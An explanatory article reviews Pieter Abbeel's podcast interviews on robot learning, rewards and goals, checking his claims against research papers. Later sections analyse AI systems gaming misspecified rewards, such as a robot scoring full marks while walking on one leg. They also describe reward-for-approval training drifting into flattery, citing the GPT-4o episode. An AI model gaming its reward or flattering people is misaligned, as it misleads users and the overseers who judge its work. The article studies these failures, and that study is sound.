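# Pieter Abbeel as a podcast guest: what he said about robot learning, rewards, general intelligence and safety

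## Who is Pieter Abbeel, and which interviews are on record?

Pieter Abbeel, born in Antwerp in 1977, is a professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley. He directs the Berkeley Robot Learning Lab, which works on getting robots to learn skills from data and practice instead of programming each motion. He also co-founded Covariant, a company that makes AI for warehouse robots, and since December 2025 he has led the team that builds Amazon's base AI model. Between 2017 and 2021 he gave six interviews on five podcasts and video series, mostly to technical audiences. He talked about how robots learn, where their goals should come from and what machines still could not do.

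### From helicopters to Amazon

Abbeel studied electrical engineering at KU Leuven in Belgium and then moved to Stanford, where he was Andrew Ng's first PhD student, according to the notes for TWIML's *Reinforcement Learning Deep Dive with Pieter Abbeel* (2017). His 2008 thesis was about teaching robots through demonstration and trial and error. One of the problems he worked on was helicopter flight, which he still used as an example ten years later.

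Abbeel told Jon Krohn, the host of SuperDataScience's *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2021), that he became a professor at Berkeley in 2008 and took a long time to find the right research directions for his group. Sometime between 2011 and 2013, the group took up deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions to take. Abbeel credits John Schulman, then a PhD student and later a co-founder of OpenAI, with driving that work at first.

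In 2014 Abbeel co-founded Gradescope, whose software helps instructors grade homework and exams. The education company Turnitin bought it in 2018. He joined OpenAI in 2016. In autumn 2017 he and three of his students, Peter Chen, Rocky Duan and Tianhao Zhang, started a robotics company called Embodied Intelligence, which they later renamed Covariant. By September 2021 Covariant had raised $147 million, including $80 million that July.

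Amazon hired Covariant's founders in August 2024 and licensed its models. Fortune (2025) described this as a licensing deal, though news stories often call it an acquisition. Abbeel's first title there was "Amazon Scholar, Robotics", which Amazon used when it announced a San Francisco lab for AI agents. In a December 2025 memo to employees, which Amazon published, chief executive Andy Jassy wrote that Abbeel would lead "our frontier model research team", the group that builds the base model, and would continue his work with the robotics team.

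On 1 December 2026 a group calling itself Amazon Frontier Model Research released Ergo, an open-weights model, which anyone can download and run. This is almost certainly Abbeel's group. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, reported in July that Abbeel led an effort of exactly that name and that its flagship model would appear at re:Invent, Amazon's annual cloud conference. Wilkins (2026), in *Amazon Is Gutting Its AI Division After Sustained Failure*, also reported that staff and computing power were moving to a frontier-model effort under him. The two articles link to the same Business Insider report, so they are hardly independent, but Jassy had already given Abbeel the job in his memo. Nothing suggests that the leadership changed between July and December.

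Ergo is a model for software work and office tasks, not robotics. In Amazon's (2026) published figures, it came first among American open-weights models on all seven coding benchmarks reported. On Amazon's private software-engineering test, it solved 65.4% of tasks at the first attempt, compared with 85.3% for Anthropic's closed model Opus 5.5.

All six interviews predate Abbeel's job at Amazon, so it cannot have influenced them. He was already running his own company, Covariant, however, when an interviewer asked him in August 2021, a month after it raised its $80 million, whether it could have worked five or ten years earlier. He credited recent progress in vision and learning and concluded, "Luckily, yes, we were right and it is working." He may well have been right, but he was also a founder talking about his own product, which is relevant to his 2021 remarks on what robots could do commercially.

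### The six interviews

The list includes four more interviews. *Reinforcement Learning for Industrial AI with Pieter Abbeel* (2021) is a second TWIML episode. Abbeel's former supervisor interviewed him for deeplearning.ai's series *Heroes of Deep Learning*. He was also the guest on the tenth episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Pieter Abbeel*, and on an episode of *Gradient Dissent* with the same title. *Gradient Dissent* is the podcast of Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools for machine-learning developers.

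| Interview | Date | Host | Length | Abbeel's work at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWIML, episode 28 | 17 June 2017 | Sam Charrington | not listed | Berkeley; research scientist at OpenAI; Gradescope |
| *Heroes of Deep Learning* | probably 2017 | Andrew Ng | over 14 minutes | Berkeley; OpenAI or, if late in the year, Embodied Intelligence |
| Lex Fridman Podcast, episode 10 | 16 December 2018 | Lex Fridman | not listed | Berkeley; Embodied Intelligence |
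| TWIML, episode 476 | 19 April 2021 | Sam Charrington | not listed | Berkeley; chief scientist of Covariant |
| SuperDataScience, episode 503 | 7 September 2021 | Jon Krohn | over 67 minutes | Berkeley; Covariant |
| Weights & Biases (*Gradient Dissent*) | recorded August 2021, published 7 October 2021 | Lukas Biewald | about 57 minutes | Berkeley; chief scientist of Covariant |

The Ng interview has the least certain date. Its web page is undated, but the introduction there mentions Embodied Intelligence, so that text dates from after the company's founding in autumn 2017. The recording could be some months older. The Lex Fridman Podcast introduced Abbeel only as a Berkeley professor and lab director, although he had been running a robotics company for a year by then.

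Full transcripts exist for four of the six, and none is free of errors. Speech-recognition software produced the Fridman transcript, which is on the website of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It has "Mojoko Hopper" where Abbeel must have said MuJoCo Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and "Brad" for his lab's robot BRETT (the Berkeley Robot for the Elimination of Tedious Tasks). Weights & Biases warns readers that an outside service made its transcript and that it may contain inaccuracies. In the SuperDataScience transcript, "the deeper out class at Berkeley" is surely the deep RL class, and the "carpool game" is cart-pole, a standard beginner's exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart. These errors are easy to correct because the intended word is obvious, but a dropped "not" would be harder to spot, so a surprising claim that depends on one word is worth checking against the audio.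 The transcript of the Ng interview is not on the series' own page, which lists only topics and their starting times.

The written record is thinner still for the two TWIML episodes, which have only show notes that list topics and contain no quotations. The 2021 notes show that the conversation touched on whether practical work had changed Abbeel's opinion of end-to-end deep learning, in which a single network does the whole job from raw input to final output. They do not include his answer. Show notes can also mislead about what they cover. SuperDataScience's written overview describes Abbeel as "spending a lot of time on one-shot pattern recognition", but in the transcript below it he calls this what AI already did well and says his own interest lies in behaviour that unfolds over time. The TWIML notes are therefore good evidence of when he appeared and what came up, but no evidence of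 what he thought.

### A hundred actions and a score of three

Nearly everything Abbeel said in these interviews builds on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system acts, receives a score, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. About ten minutes into their interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked him why RL works at all when the score comes late and rarely. Abbeel answered by discussing the opposite question of why RL needs so much experience.

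Suppose, he said, that a system takes 100 actions and then gets a score of three. That score means nothing on its own. The system tries another 100 actions and gets a two. The lower score shows that the second run was worse, but not which actions made it worse, since either run may have mixed good moves with bad ones. The algorithm needs many runs to pick out what is consistently present when the score is high and what is consistently present when it is low.

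In this example, the reward function is the rule that gave one run a three and the other a two. It defines what the system learns to achieve, because the system has no other measure of success. The policy is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the system observes at each moment into an action. Here it produced all 200 actions. Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions led to the later reward.

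Abbeel then described the policy gradient, a family of methods that make the actions present in good runs more likely and those present in bad runs less likely. In its simplest textbook form, the update after one run is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{100}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's adjustable numbers, and $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. $R$ is the score for the run, $b$ is a typical score to compare it with, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. If $b$ is 2.5, the average of Abbeel's two scores, the first run gets a weight of +0.5 and the second −0.5. The same weight applies to every action in a run, so the blunders in the better run become more likely along with the good moves. Over many runs, the blunders appear about as often in low-scoring runs as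 in high-scoring ones, so their effects cancel.

A toy calculation (not Abbeel's) gives a sense of how many runs are needed. Suppose that at each of the 100 steps in a run, a coin flip decides between two actions, one worth a point more than the other. The other 99 steps add noise to the total with a standard deviation of about five points, which hides the one-point effect of any single step. It takes roughly 400 runs, or 40,000 actions, for that one-point difference to reach two standard errors. The same 400 runs serve for all 100 steps, though the worse action will still look better at about two of them. Real tasks are usually harder, because one early action changes which situations come later.

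Fridman objected that RL seems to learn faster than it should on paper. Abbeel explained that although a helicopter is very complicated, simple linear feedback control is enough to hold it in a hover. The controller measures how far the helicopter has drifted and applies a correction in proportion. A neural network built from rectified linear units (units that pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise) behaves like a patchwork of such controllers, one for each region of situations, with neighbouring controllers sharing most of what they have learned. RL therefore has less to learn than the size of the network suggests. Abbeel offered this as his intuition, not as a proven result, and it fits balance and movement much better than tasks like planning a week.

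He seemed to agree about the limits. When Fridman asked whether the intuition carries over to the messier real world, Abbeel talked about time scales. A student decides to do a PhD, but physically carries out that decision by contracting and relaxing muscle fibres over the following years. Tracing an outcome back over that much time was, he said in 2018, "completely beyond what any current RL algorithm can do". He thought it would take hierarchical reasoning, which plans in large steps and fills in the small ones, at a level that did not yet exist.

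Machines have since become much better at long tasks, at least on computers. The group Abbeel now leads tests models on a task set called Ultra Long Horizon. In Amazon's results, Ergo solved 20.5% of the tasks at the first attempt and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 solved 72.6%. Those scores don't show whether RL solved the credit-assignment problem or training on human text avoided it.

Imitation learning also avoids the credit assignment problem, by training a policy to copy human demonstrations. Abbeel described a version to Weights & Biases in which a person steers the robot with a joystick, and a network learns to predict the person's commands from what the robot sees. If someone had steered the robot through the 100 actions in his earlier example, the network would have 100 demonstrated actions to learn from instead of a single score of three. In the formula above, this amounts to replacing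 $(R-b)$ with 1 and using the person's actions instead of the robot's. The method treats every demonstrated action as right, so there is no credit to assign. However, the robot also copies the person's mistakes, and copying alone can't lead it to a better method than the one it was shown. Abbeel treated imitation as a starting point, with RL refining the details afterwards.

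## How did he say robots would learn to do useful work?

Abbeel described much the same method, imitation first and then RL, to Andrew Ng in about 2017 and to *Gradient Dissent* in August 2021. But his expectations of simulation changed. In 2018 he talked about training robots in many crude simulators at once. By 2021 his company was putting robots into warehouses, and he thought they also needed data from real jobs.

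### Demonstrations first, then practice

Abbeel's reasons for not starting with RL were safety and speed. He told Ng that a self-driving car company relying on RL alone would probably have a lot of accidents before its cars did anything useful. RL is also slow because of exploration, since a robot that has never picked up a box gets the same low score for every attempt and has nothing to learn from until it succeeds by luck. A person already knows roughly what a good grasp looks like, so copying that person gets the robot close enough to succeed some of the time. RL is good at improving the robot's performance from there.

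He also gave reasons to go beyond imitation. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said that ordinary imitation learning doesn't include a goal, and he doubted that a car that only reacts would handle new situations well. The example he gave Ng was a software assistant for offices that books flights and meetings. At first people do the work behind the scenes, and the software learns to suggest replies they can click on. Later, RL rewards the software for planning meetings quickly and keeping users happy, which imitation alone doesn't optimize for.

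Abbeel told Fridman that a person steering a robot by remote control could teach it a basic skill, such as picking up a bottle from anywhere on a table and putting it on a target, in ten minutes. At Covariant he looked for even faster methods. A worker can hold the suction cup in their hand while a camera tracks it, or just mark on a photograph where the robot should pick. These demonstrations are less exact, but a worker can produce far more of them in an hour, and Abbeel expected a neural network to tolerate the noise.

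In 2018 he was most excited about robots that learn by watching a person do a task. The robot sees a human hand and has to work out what its own gripper should do. Chelsea Finn led this work at Berkeley, and Abbeel compared it to machine translation. The system trains on tasks with both human and robot demonstrations, and learns to translate from the human's to the robot's. After that, a human demonstration of a new task can be enough for the robot to do it.

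Self-play gets around the exploration problem without a teacher. When a system plays against a copy of itself, one side wins and the other loses, so it sees a better and a worse way to play in every game. A beginner learns as much from this as an expert does, because its opponent is always equally good. Abbeel thought that turning more problems into self-play "would go really, really far", but he didn't know how to do it for most of them. Unlike a game, a task such as building a hut has no opponent. Without self-play, designers have to write a reward function that scores partial progress, and he found this so time-consuming that they might as well demonstrate the task.

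### Many bad simulators instead of one good one

The RL stage still takes a lot of practice, which is slow on real robots. Simulated practice is fast, but every simulator is wrong in small ways, and a policy can come to depend on those errors.

Domain randomisation deals with this by using many simulators, none of them accurate. The designer lists the things a simulator may get wrong, such as friction, weight or lighting, and chooses a range for each. Every practice run draws new random values from those ranges, and a single policy has to do well across all of them:

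$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[R(\pi_\theta,\xi)\big]$$

Here $\xi$ is one set of values, $p$ is the distribution they come from, and $R$ is the score the policy $\pi_\theta$ gets in that version of the world. A trick that works only at one level of friction fails in most runs, so training discourages it and favours behaviour that works in all the simulators. Abbeel hoped that the real world would then be "just another one of them".

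He had worked on this at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017 with Josh Tobin and others. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017), they trained a network on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it could locate real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

The randomness seemed to matter a lot in a recent tennis experiment. In *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained a humanoid robot in simulation, varying the air drag on the ball fourfold and the robot's body mass by 25% either way. The real robot then returned 90.9% of forehands. When they trained it without varying the ball's physics, it returned 16.7%. The samples are tiny (the percentages match 10 out of 11 and 1 out of 6), but a gap that large is unlikely to be luck.

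In 2021 Abbeel still called domain randomisation powerful, but he told *Gradient Dissent* that "today's simulated data" alone could not make a robot highly reliable. The method covers only the variation that somebody thought to include. A warehouse can hold a million different products, new products and packaging can arrive the following week, and the items lie differently in the bin every time.

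### Why 90% is not enough

Lukas Biewald, the host of *Gradient Dissent*, asked why people heard such conflicting things about robots. Laundry folding was supposed to be impossible, yet there were videos of robots doing it well. Abbeel, whose lab had made one of those videos, said the robot folded only towels, within a limited range of sizes, at a convenient table. He compared such videos to filming the one free throw you made and playing it on repeat.

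Most software is useful long before it is reliable. A spam filter that catches 30% of spam saves its user some work. A robot that succeeds 30% of the time probably makes a mess the other 70%, and cleaning up takes more effort than the robot saved. The robot often can't detect that it has failed, so it can't call for help and may send a customer the wrong item. Abbeel estimated that warehouse robots became commercially viable at a success rate between 99.5% and 99.9%, where they need almost no supervision.

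The figures below, which are not Abbeel's, assume that a robot makes 600 picks an hour and that each pick succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance of $n$ successful picks in a row is then $p^n$, where $p$ is the success rate.

| Success rate | Failures per hour | Chance of a flawless 30-second clip (5 picks) | Chance of a flawless hour (600 picks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 59% | practically zero |
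| 99.5% | 3 | 98% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 99.5% | 55% |

A short clip is therefore weak evidence of reliability. The 90% robot looks perfect in more than half of its clips, although it fails once a minute. This is why Covariant published an uncut, hour-long recording, which Abbeel described to SuperDataScience. An hour is much better evidence, though not conclusive. A 99.5% robot has a flawless hour about one time in 20, so a company that films for a few days can expect to record one.

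The same numbers help to explain his threshold. If a person needs one minute to sort out each failure, the 90% robot keeps that person busy for the whole hour, which is as long as picking the items by hand at the same speed would take. At 99.5%, sorting out failures takes three minutes an hour, so one person can look after 20 robots. But if each failure takes only ten seconds to fix, even the 90% robot saves most of the labour. The threshold therefore depends on how long failures take to fix, and it won't be 99.5% for every robot.

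Biewald similarly objected that he would gladly buy a robot that folded 90% of his clothes. Abbeel agreed that this would be great if the other 10% just stayed in a heap. But he suspected that the robot would instead fold nearly everything, then make a mistake at the end and knock the whole pile onto the floor, out of its reach. He admitted that he was being a bit cynical. Still, anyone assessing a household robot should ask how bad its failures are, because the average success rate doesn't measure that.

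His favourite example of an impressive but unreliable robot was OpenAI's hand that solved a Rubik's cube. He told SuperDataScience that he believed its success rate was "around maybe 50%". OpenAI's paper, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), gives 60% for scrambles that take 15 turns to undo and 20% for the hardest, which take 26. His estimate is reasonable for the easier scrambles but much too high for the hardest. The lower figure strengthens his point that the hand was unreliable, since the host, Jon Krohn, said he would not have been surprised by 90% or 99%.

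### Data from robots at work

Reliability is also why Abbeel wanted data from real deployments. As a robot improves, it makes fewer of the mistakes it could learn from. In the example above, a robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time fails once every 100 minutes. He had made this point to Ng about cars, saying that human drivers have a bad accident perhaps once in three million miles, so a car that drives as well as they do rarely encounters the situations it most needs to practise. A fleet helps because robots can pool their experience, as he noted in a podcast outside the six interviews that Intel wrote up in about 2020. A hundred of the robots in the example would produce 60 failures an hour to study.

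Robots need data to learn, but no warehouse will let a company collect data with a robot that doesn't work, so Covariant had to get its robots to a usable level first. Even then, Abbeel said, more data was not enough. His engineers often had to redesign the network so it could absorb the data, change how they labelled it, or choose a different loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. A robot that had learned to handle groceries needed a good deal of new data before it could handle clothes or electrical supplies, though a person could make the switch the same day.

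He was doubtful about the popular shortcut of training a network on a huge amount of general data and then adjusting it with a few examples of the new task. He thought this would reach 90% quickly, but said it wasn't clear that it could reach 99.9%.

He was not against training on general data in itself. The TWIML notes for April 2021 list his work on combining RL with unsupervised learning, which needs no human labels, and his paper *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*. They also list goal-directed RL, the changing needs of industrial customers and "three problem domains" for his models, without naming the domains. The shorter notes for TWIML's 2017 episode describe a discussion of RL as a way for robots to learn by trial and error.

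CURL, another paper in the 2021 notes, uses a method that Abbeel explained on SuperDataScience five months later. The method starts with two photographs and makes two altered copies of each, perhaps one in black and white and one cropped. A network turns each copy into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists more similar for copies of the same photograph and less similar for copies of different ones, so the network learns what stays the same about an object without anyone labeling it. For a robot, images taken moments apart should also produce similar lists. Abbeel said that with this method, RL from camera images learned as efficiently on standard simulated tests as RL with direct access to the simulated world's true state.

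### When could a robot beat Roger Federer?

Fridman opened their 2018 interview by asking when a fully autonomous robot could beat Federer at tennis. Abbeel said the software was missing and the hardware was "nowhere near either". He estimated that the hardware would take maybe 10 or 15 years (2028 to 2033) but didn't estimate when the software would be ready. He thought a robot on wheels would probably come sooner, and that a fixed industrial arm could learn to hit balls from a machine using reinforcement learning and perhaps a little practice in simulation.

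Robots can now run fast enough. In August 2026 a humanoid ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds at a robot competition in Beijing, beating Usain Bolt's record of 9.58, according to ABC News' *Chinese humanoid robots smash human records in 100m sprint and high jump* (2026). The winning time in the final four days later was 8.64 seconds, down from a best of over 12 at the previous year's games, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026). But these robots ran in a straight line and did not have to stop, turn and swing a racket.

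The tennis-playing robots are less advanced. Zhang and colleagues' robot returned 90.9% of forehands and 77.8% of backhands. They counted any ball that landed in the opponent's court, because the robot usually missed its target by three metres or more. Another humanoid, in *ATHLETE (2026)*, hit 27 of 30 forehands but got only 14 of them over the net. Robots are further along in table tennis, where they have less ground to cover. The robot in *HITTER (2025)* returned 24 of 26 balls and once kept up a rally of 106 shots with a person. Abbeel's warning about highlights applies here too, because a robot that returns 92% of balls would keep up a rally that long only about one time in 70, assuming it hit half the shots. The balls were probably easier than those in the test, or this was the best of many rallies.

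In August 2026, a humanoid robot from the company Galbot played singles against the former champion Zheng Jie in Beijing. Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) describes it trading forehands and backhands with her, falling on its back after a high ball and getting up within seconds. The newspaper is state-run, the match was an exhibition, and the article gives no score. Zhang and colleagues' robot had relied on a motion-capture system around the court to locate the ball. Galbot's robot used its own pair of cameras instead, according to IT之家's *全球首款全自主打网球机器人亮相，与运动员开展人机混双对打* (2026), which cites the state broadcaster CCTV. If that is right, it removes one of the main obstacles to a robot that can play anywhere.

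Abbeel's forecast looks reasonable and perhaps a little cautious. Eight years later, the separate physical abilities mostly exist, but nobody has shown them together in one machine at a near-professional level. The earliest date he forecast is still two years away.

The tennis work supports his recipe more clearly than it supports his timeline. When Zhang and colleagues tried RL from scratch, it never learned the task. It worked once they added five hours of recorded movements from five amateur players, such as single strokes and sidesteps, and let RL correct and combine them. *Towards Professional Tennis Styles for Humanoid Robots with Adaptive Motion Planning (2026)* comes closer to learning by watching, because its robots learned strokes from broadcast video, including 179 minutes of Federer. Self-play may come next, as Zhang and colleagues suggest that reaching a professional's level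 may require training several agents together.

### Did robots need deployment data?

Abbeel also predicted how people would solve robotics. One possibility was to first build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do, and have it solve robotics. He told *Gradient Dissent* he believed the only way to get there sooner was to put robots into real jobs, train them on the resulting data, and repeat. He then softened this, saying that somebody might surprise him but that he would bet on deployment data.

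The tennis robots count against the strong version of the claim. Zhang and colleagues used no data from real matches and didn't need to measure the ball's physics precisely, because random variation in the simulator was enough. Their result also fits poorly with a prediction in Intel's write-up that within five years the best simulators would be driven largely by real-world data. However, their robot returned about 85% of balls, and Abbeel never denied that simulation could get a robot that far. His claim was about the last few per cent, which a tennis rally doesn't test because missing a ball has no serious consequences.

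Better evidence comes from robot foundation models, which are large networks trained on many tasks and robots, then adapted by engineers to a particular job. In *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence further trained such a model on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections from people who took over when it went wrong. This is very close to the loop that Abbeel described. On some of the hardest tasks, learning from experience more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These results don't establish whether the loop can reach his threshold. Halving a 10% failure rate, for example, leaves 5%, which is ten times the 0.5% failure rate of a robot that succeeds 99.5% of the time.

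Abbeel was probably right that real experience matters for reliability, but calling it the only way was too strong. The general problem is still unsolved. In August 2026, ABC News reported that, according to experts, humanoid robots were still used mostly for demonstrations, performances and research. Abbeel had expected the first useful robots to appear in warehouses and perhaps on farms, where there is always another item to pick and few people get in the way.

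## Where did he say a robot's goals should come from?

A warehouse robot's goal is easy to score because the item either reaches the right box or it doesn't. Few tasks in a home or a conversation can be scored so easily. In the interviews, Abbeel suggested that people could compare stretches of behaviour, demonstrate the task or say how happy they were with the result. He also suggested that robots could learn a lot from play before they had any task, and he thought a robot could learn to be liked. He said little about what happens when the reward is wrong, although he was publishing research on that problem in the same years.

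### Better or worse, instead of 1.5 or 1.7

Abbeel said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people find it very hard to supply the numerical rewards that RL normally uses. Hardly anyone can say whether a robot's behaviour deserves a 1.5 or a 1.7. It is much easier to make a preference comparison, such as saying that the last five minutes were nicer than the five before.

His example was a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from comparisons alone. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the method, which has three parts running at the same time:

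1. The policy acts in the simulator, and an RL algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward. The reward comes from a second neural network, which predicts what the person wants.
2. The program picks pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls them equal or says that they can't be compared.
3. Training adjusts the reward network to fit all the choices the person has made so far.

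As the reward network improves, the policy changes, which produces new behaviour for the person to compare. To fit the network to the choices, the method needs a rule that turns rewards into a probability of being preferred:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the total predicted rewards over clips A and B. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the gap between two players' ratings determines the chance that one beats the other. If Abbeel's 1.7 and 1.5 are the two totals, the formula gives a 55% chance that the person prefers the clip with the higher total. This is close to even odds, which fits his point that people can't tell such scores apart. A gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so totals of 101.7 and 101.5 also give 55%, and nobody has to decide what a score of zero means.

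Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since they sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. This caps the predicted preference at 95%, however large the difference.

The robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Abbeel usually starts robots with demonstrations, but a demonstration would have been awkward here because no person has a body like the robot's. With comparisons, the person only has to recognise a good backflip. Abbeel had co-written the 2015 paper that introduced the RL algorithm used to train the robot.

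With 700 human comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary RL with the true reward on eight standard simulated robot tasks. Atari games were harder. Even with 5,500 comparisons, the system never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because very short clips of that game are confusing.

In his summary for Fridman, Abbeel didn't mention that the person has to keep giving feedback during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to win any, and played endless identical rallies. The reward network had learned only part of the goal, so the policy was trained on an incomplete reward.

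His five-minute stretches would also take far longer to judge than the clips in the experiment. Comparing 900 stretches, each with the one before, would take about 75 hours. Each judgement would cover so many actions that the credit assignment problem would return, because the network would have to learn which moments the person had liked.

### The forecast about assistants

The office assistant that Abbeel described to Ng would copy people first and learn through RL later. OpenAI followed a similar order with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt. The researchers trained a reward network to predict these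 rankings, then used RL to train the model to write answers that the network would score highly.

People preferred the answers of a newly trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models were the same size, people preferred the new model's answers 85% of the time.

Abbeel predicted the order correctly about five years early, but he expected the reward to come from the results of real use, including how long a booking took and how the user felt about it. OpenAI instead rewarded its model for answers that contractors would probably like. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers, rather than to human values in general.

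### Play before work

By 2021 Abbeel was especially excited about what a robot could learn through what he called play, before anyone gave it a task. He told SuperDataScience that young children slam their toys on the floor and bite them, and that this play lets them later learn more quickly to cook a meal or help in the garden. He wanted robots to choose their own experience in a similar way, without someone telling them what to play with next.

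He said the best method at the time was to reward the system for novelty. The system stores its past experience in a replay buffer. It gets a high reward for new experience that is very different from what is stored, and a low reward for experience that is similar.

Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, give the details. As in CURL, a neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, $z$. The program finds the $k$ most similar lists among those from past experience, $z_1$ to $z_k$, and calculates the reward from their distances to the new one:

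$$r=\log\Big(1+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert z-z_j\rVert^{\,n}\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the length of each list. Suppose a robot knocks over a cup for the first time. The store contains nothing similar, so the distances are large and the reward is high. After the robot has knocked over the cup a hundred times, the store contains many close matches. The distances shrink towards zero, and so does the reward, since $\log 1=0$. The robot then gets more reward by doing something else.

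Liu and Abbeel tested this on 26 Atari games. The system played each game for 250 million steps without seeing the score, and then for 100,000 steps (just under two hours of play) with it. It reached human level on seven games. On the median game it got 47.5% of the way from random play to an expert human's score, compared with 26.8% for the algorithm it was built on.

This supports Abbeel's claim that an agent learns a game quickly after playing in it, but the play lasted about six months of continuous gaming, 2,500 times as long as the scored practice. That would be hard to repeat on a real robot. Play also didn't always help. In Asterix and Chopper Command, the system ended up scoring lower than an agent that chose its moves at random. Liu and Abbeel suspect that play helps less in games that constantly give points, because the novelty reward and the game's points can be on very different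 scales.

Abbeel told *Gradient Dissent* that play "has to be reward-free", which is true only in the sense that there is no reward for a task. The designers still write a reward function. In a real kitchen, a robot rewarded for novelty could get as much reward from smashing a plate as from stacking it.

Play also doesn't settle where a robot's goals should come from, because somebody still has to specify the task afterwards. This was easy in the Atari experiments, since the games keep score.

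### Full marks on one leg

One way to specify the task after play is to have a person compare clips of the robot, as Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) did in *PEBBLE*. An untrained robot moves at random, which gives the person little basis for preferring one clip over another. After some play, the clips show a wider range of behaviour and each answer is more informative. The program also recalculates the reward for all past experience whenever the reward network changes, so the policy can keep learning from old data.

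With this method the one-legged robot learned a backflip from 50 comparisons instead of 900. The reduction is only a rough estimate, because in both projects the researchers gave the feedback themselves and the training differed in other ways. For most of their other tests, Lee and colleagues used a scripted teacher that always chose the clip with the higher true score. Those tests are good evidence that the method is efficient, but real people give less consistent feedback.

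Their clearest example of reward misspecification was a simulated two-legged robot. A standard hand-written reward was supposed to make it walk, but the robot earned the maximum score while using only one leg. After 200 human comparisons, it walked on both. Nobody had to work out what was wrong with the original reward, because the people giving feedback could see the problem.

Abbeel presented this work in a 2021 talk. In the abstract, he called choosing the reward "the key engineering time sink" for people who use RL. In the slides (Abbeel, 2021, in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*), he gave cooking as a task whose reward is hard to define and concluded that outside games it can be hard to specify a reward correctly. He had been milder with Fridman in 2018, when he complained that detailed rewards take a long time to write but didn't mention that a robot can earn the full reward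 and still do the wrong thing.

### Could a robot learn to be loved?

Fridman asked whether the connection people feel with robots could be used to train the robots. Abbeel saw no reason why not. He said the reward could depend on how much a person likes interacting with the robot, and that the robot might then become more like a person or a pet. Comparisons could provide the signal, as they had for the backflip.

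Abbeel had just been to an event where Pepper, a small humanoid robot, helped to moderate the sessions. It had the personality of a child and kept interrupting to ask if it could join in. He knew that every line was scripted, but he still found it hard not to think of Pepper as a person. This is also a reason to be careful about rewarding a robot for being liked, because even a scripted machine can apparently get people to like it.

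At the end of the interview, Fridman asked whether RL could produce a robot that loves a person and is loved back, perhaps even in a happy marriage. Abbeel answered that a dog can't reason as well as a human, but it makes its owner very happy by being excited when the owner comes home. A robot might therefore win strong affection without human-level reasoning. He said that "is it a good thing for us or not?" was a separate question and did not pursue it.

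The comparison with dogs is a convincing argument that people could love a robot. It is less helpful on whether the robot would love them, which was half of Fridman's question, or whether they would be better off, because a company could retrain a robot every few weeks to keep its owner's attention for longer, which doesn't happen with dogs.

The preference formula shows how a reward for being liked could go wrong. If people choose a flattering answer over an equally useful blunt one 55% of the time, the reward network learns to score flattery 0.2 higher. RL then favours whichever answer scores higher instead of matching the 55% rate, so unless something limits this, a slight preference among the raters can turn into a habit of flattering nearly everyone.

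OpenAI had a problem of this kind in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, too flattering. The company withdrew the update within days. It later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Those ratings are close to Abbeel's proposed measure of how much people like the interaction.

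The evidence on companionship is more mixed, and neither of these two studies from 2025 tested a robot that had learned to be loved. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in experiments that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, at least in the short term. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 people, and those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

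A defender of Abbeel's idea could reply that the answer to flattery is better feedback, and there is good evidence for this. When Christiano and colleagues asked people to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot was standing upright, the robot learned better from their feedback than from a simulated teacher that used the true reward. InstructGPT also learned from contractors' preferences, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness. On tasks that called for using only the information supplied, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

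Training on approval can therefore make a system more honest if the people giving approval look for honesty. Judging a companion seems harder, because a contractor can check whether an answer is accurate but can't tell from a short conversation whether a year of such conversations would be good for someone.

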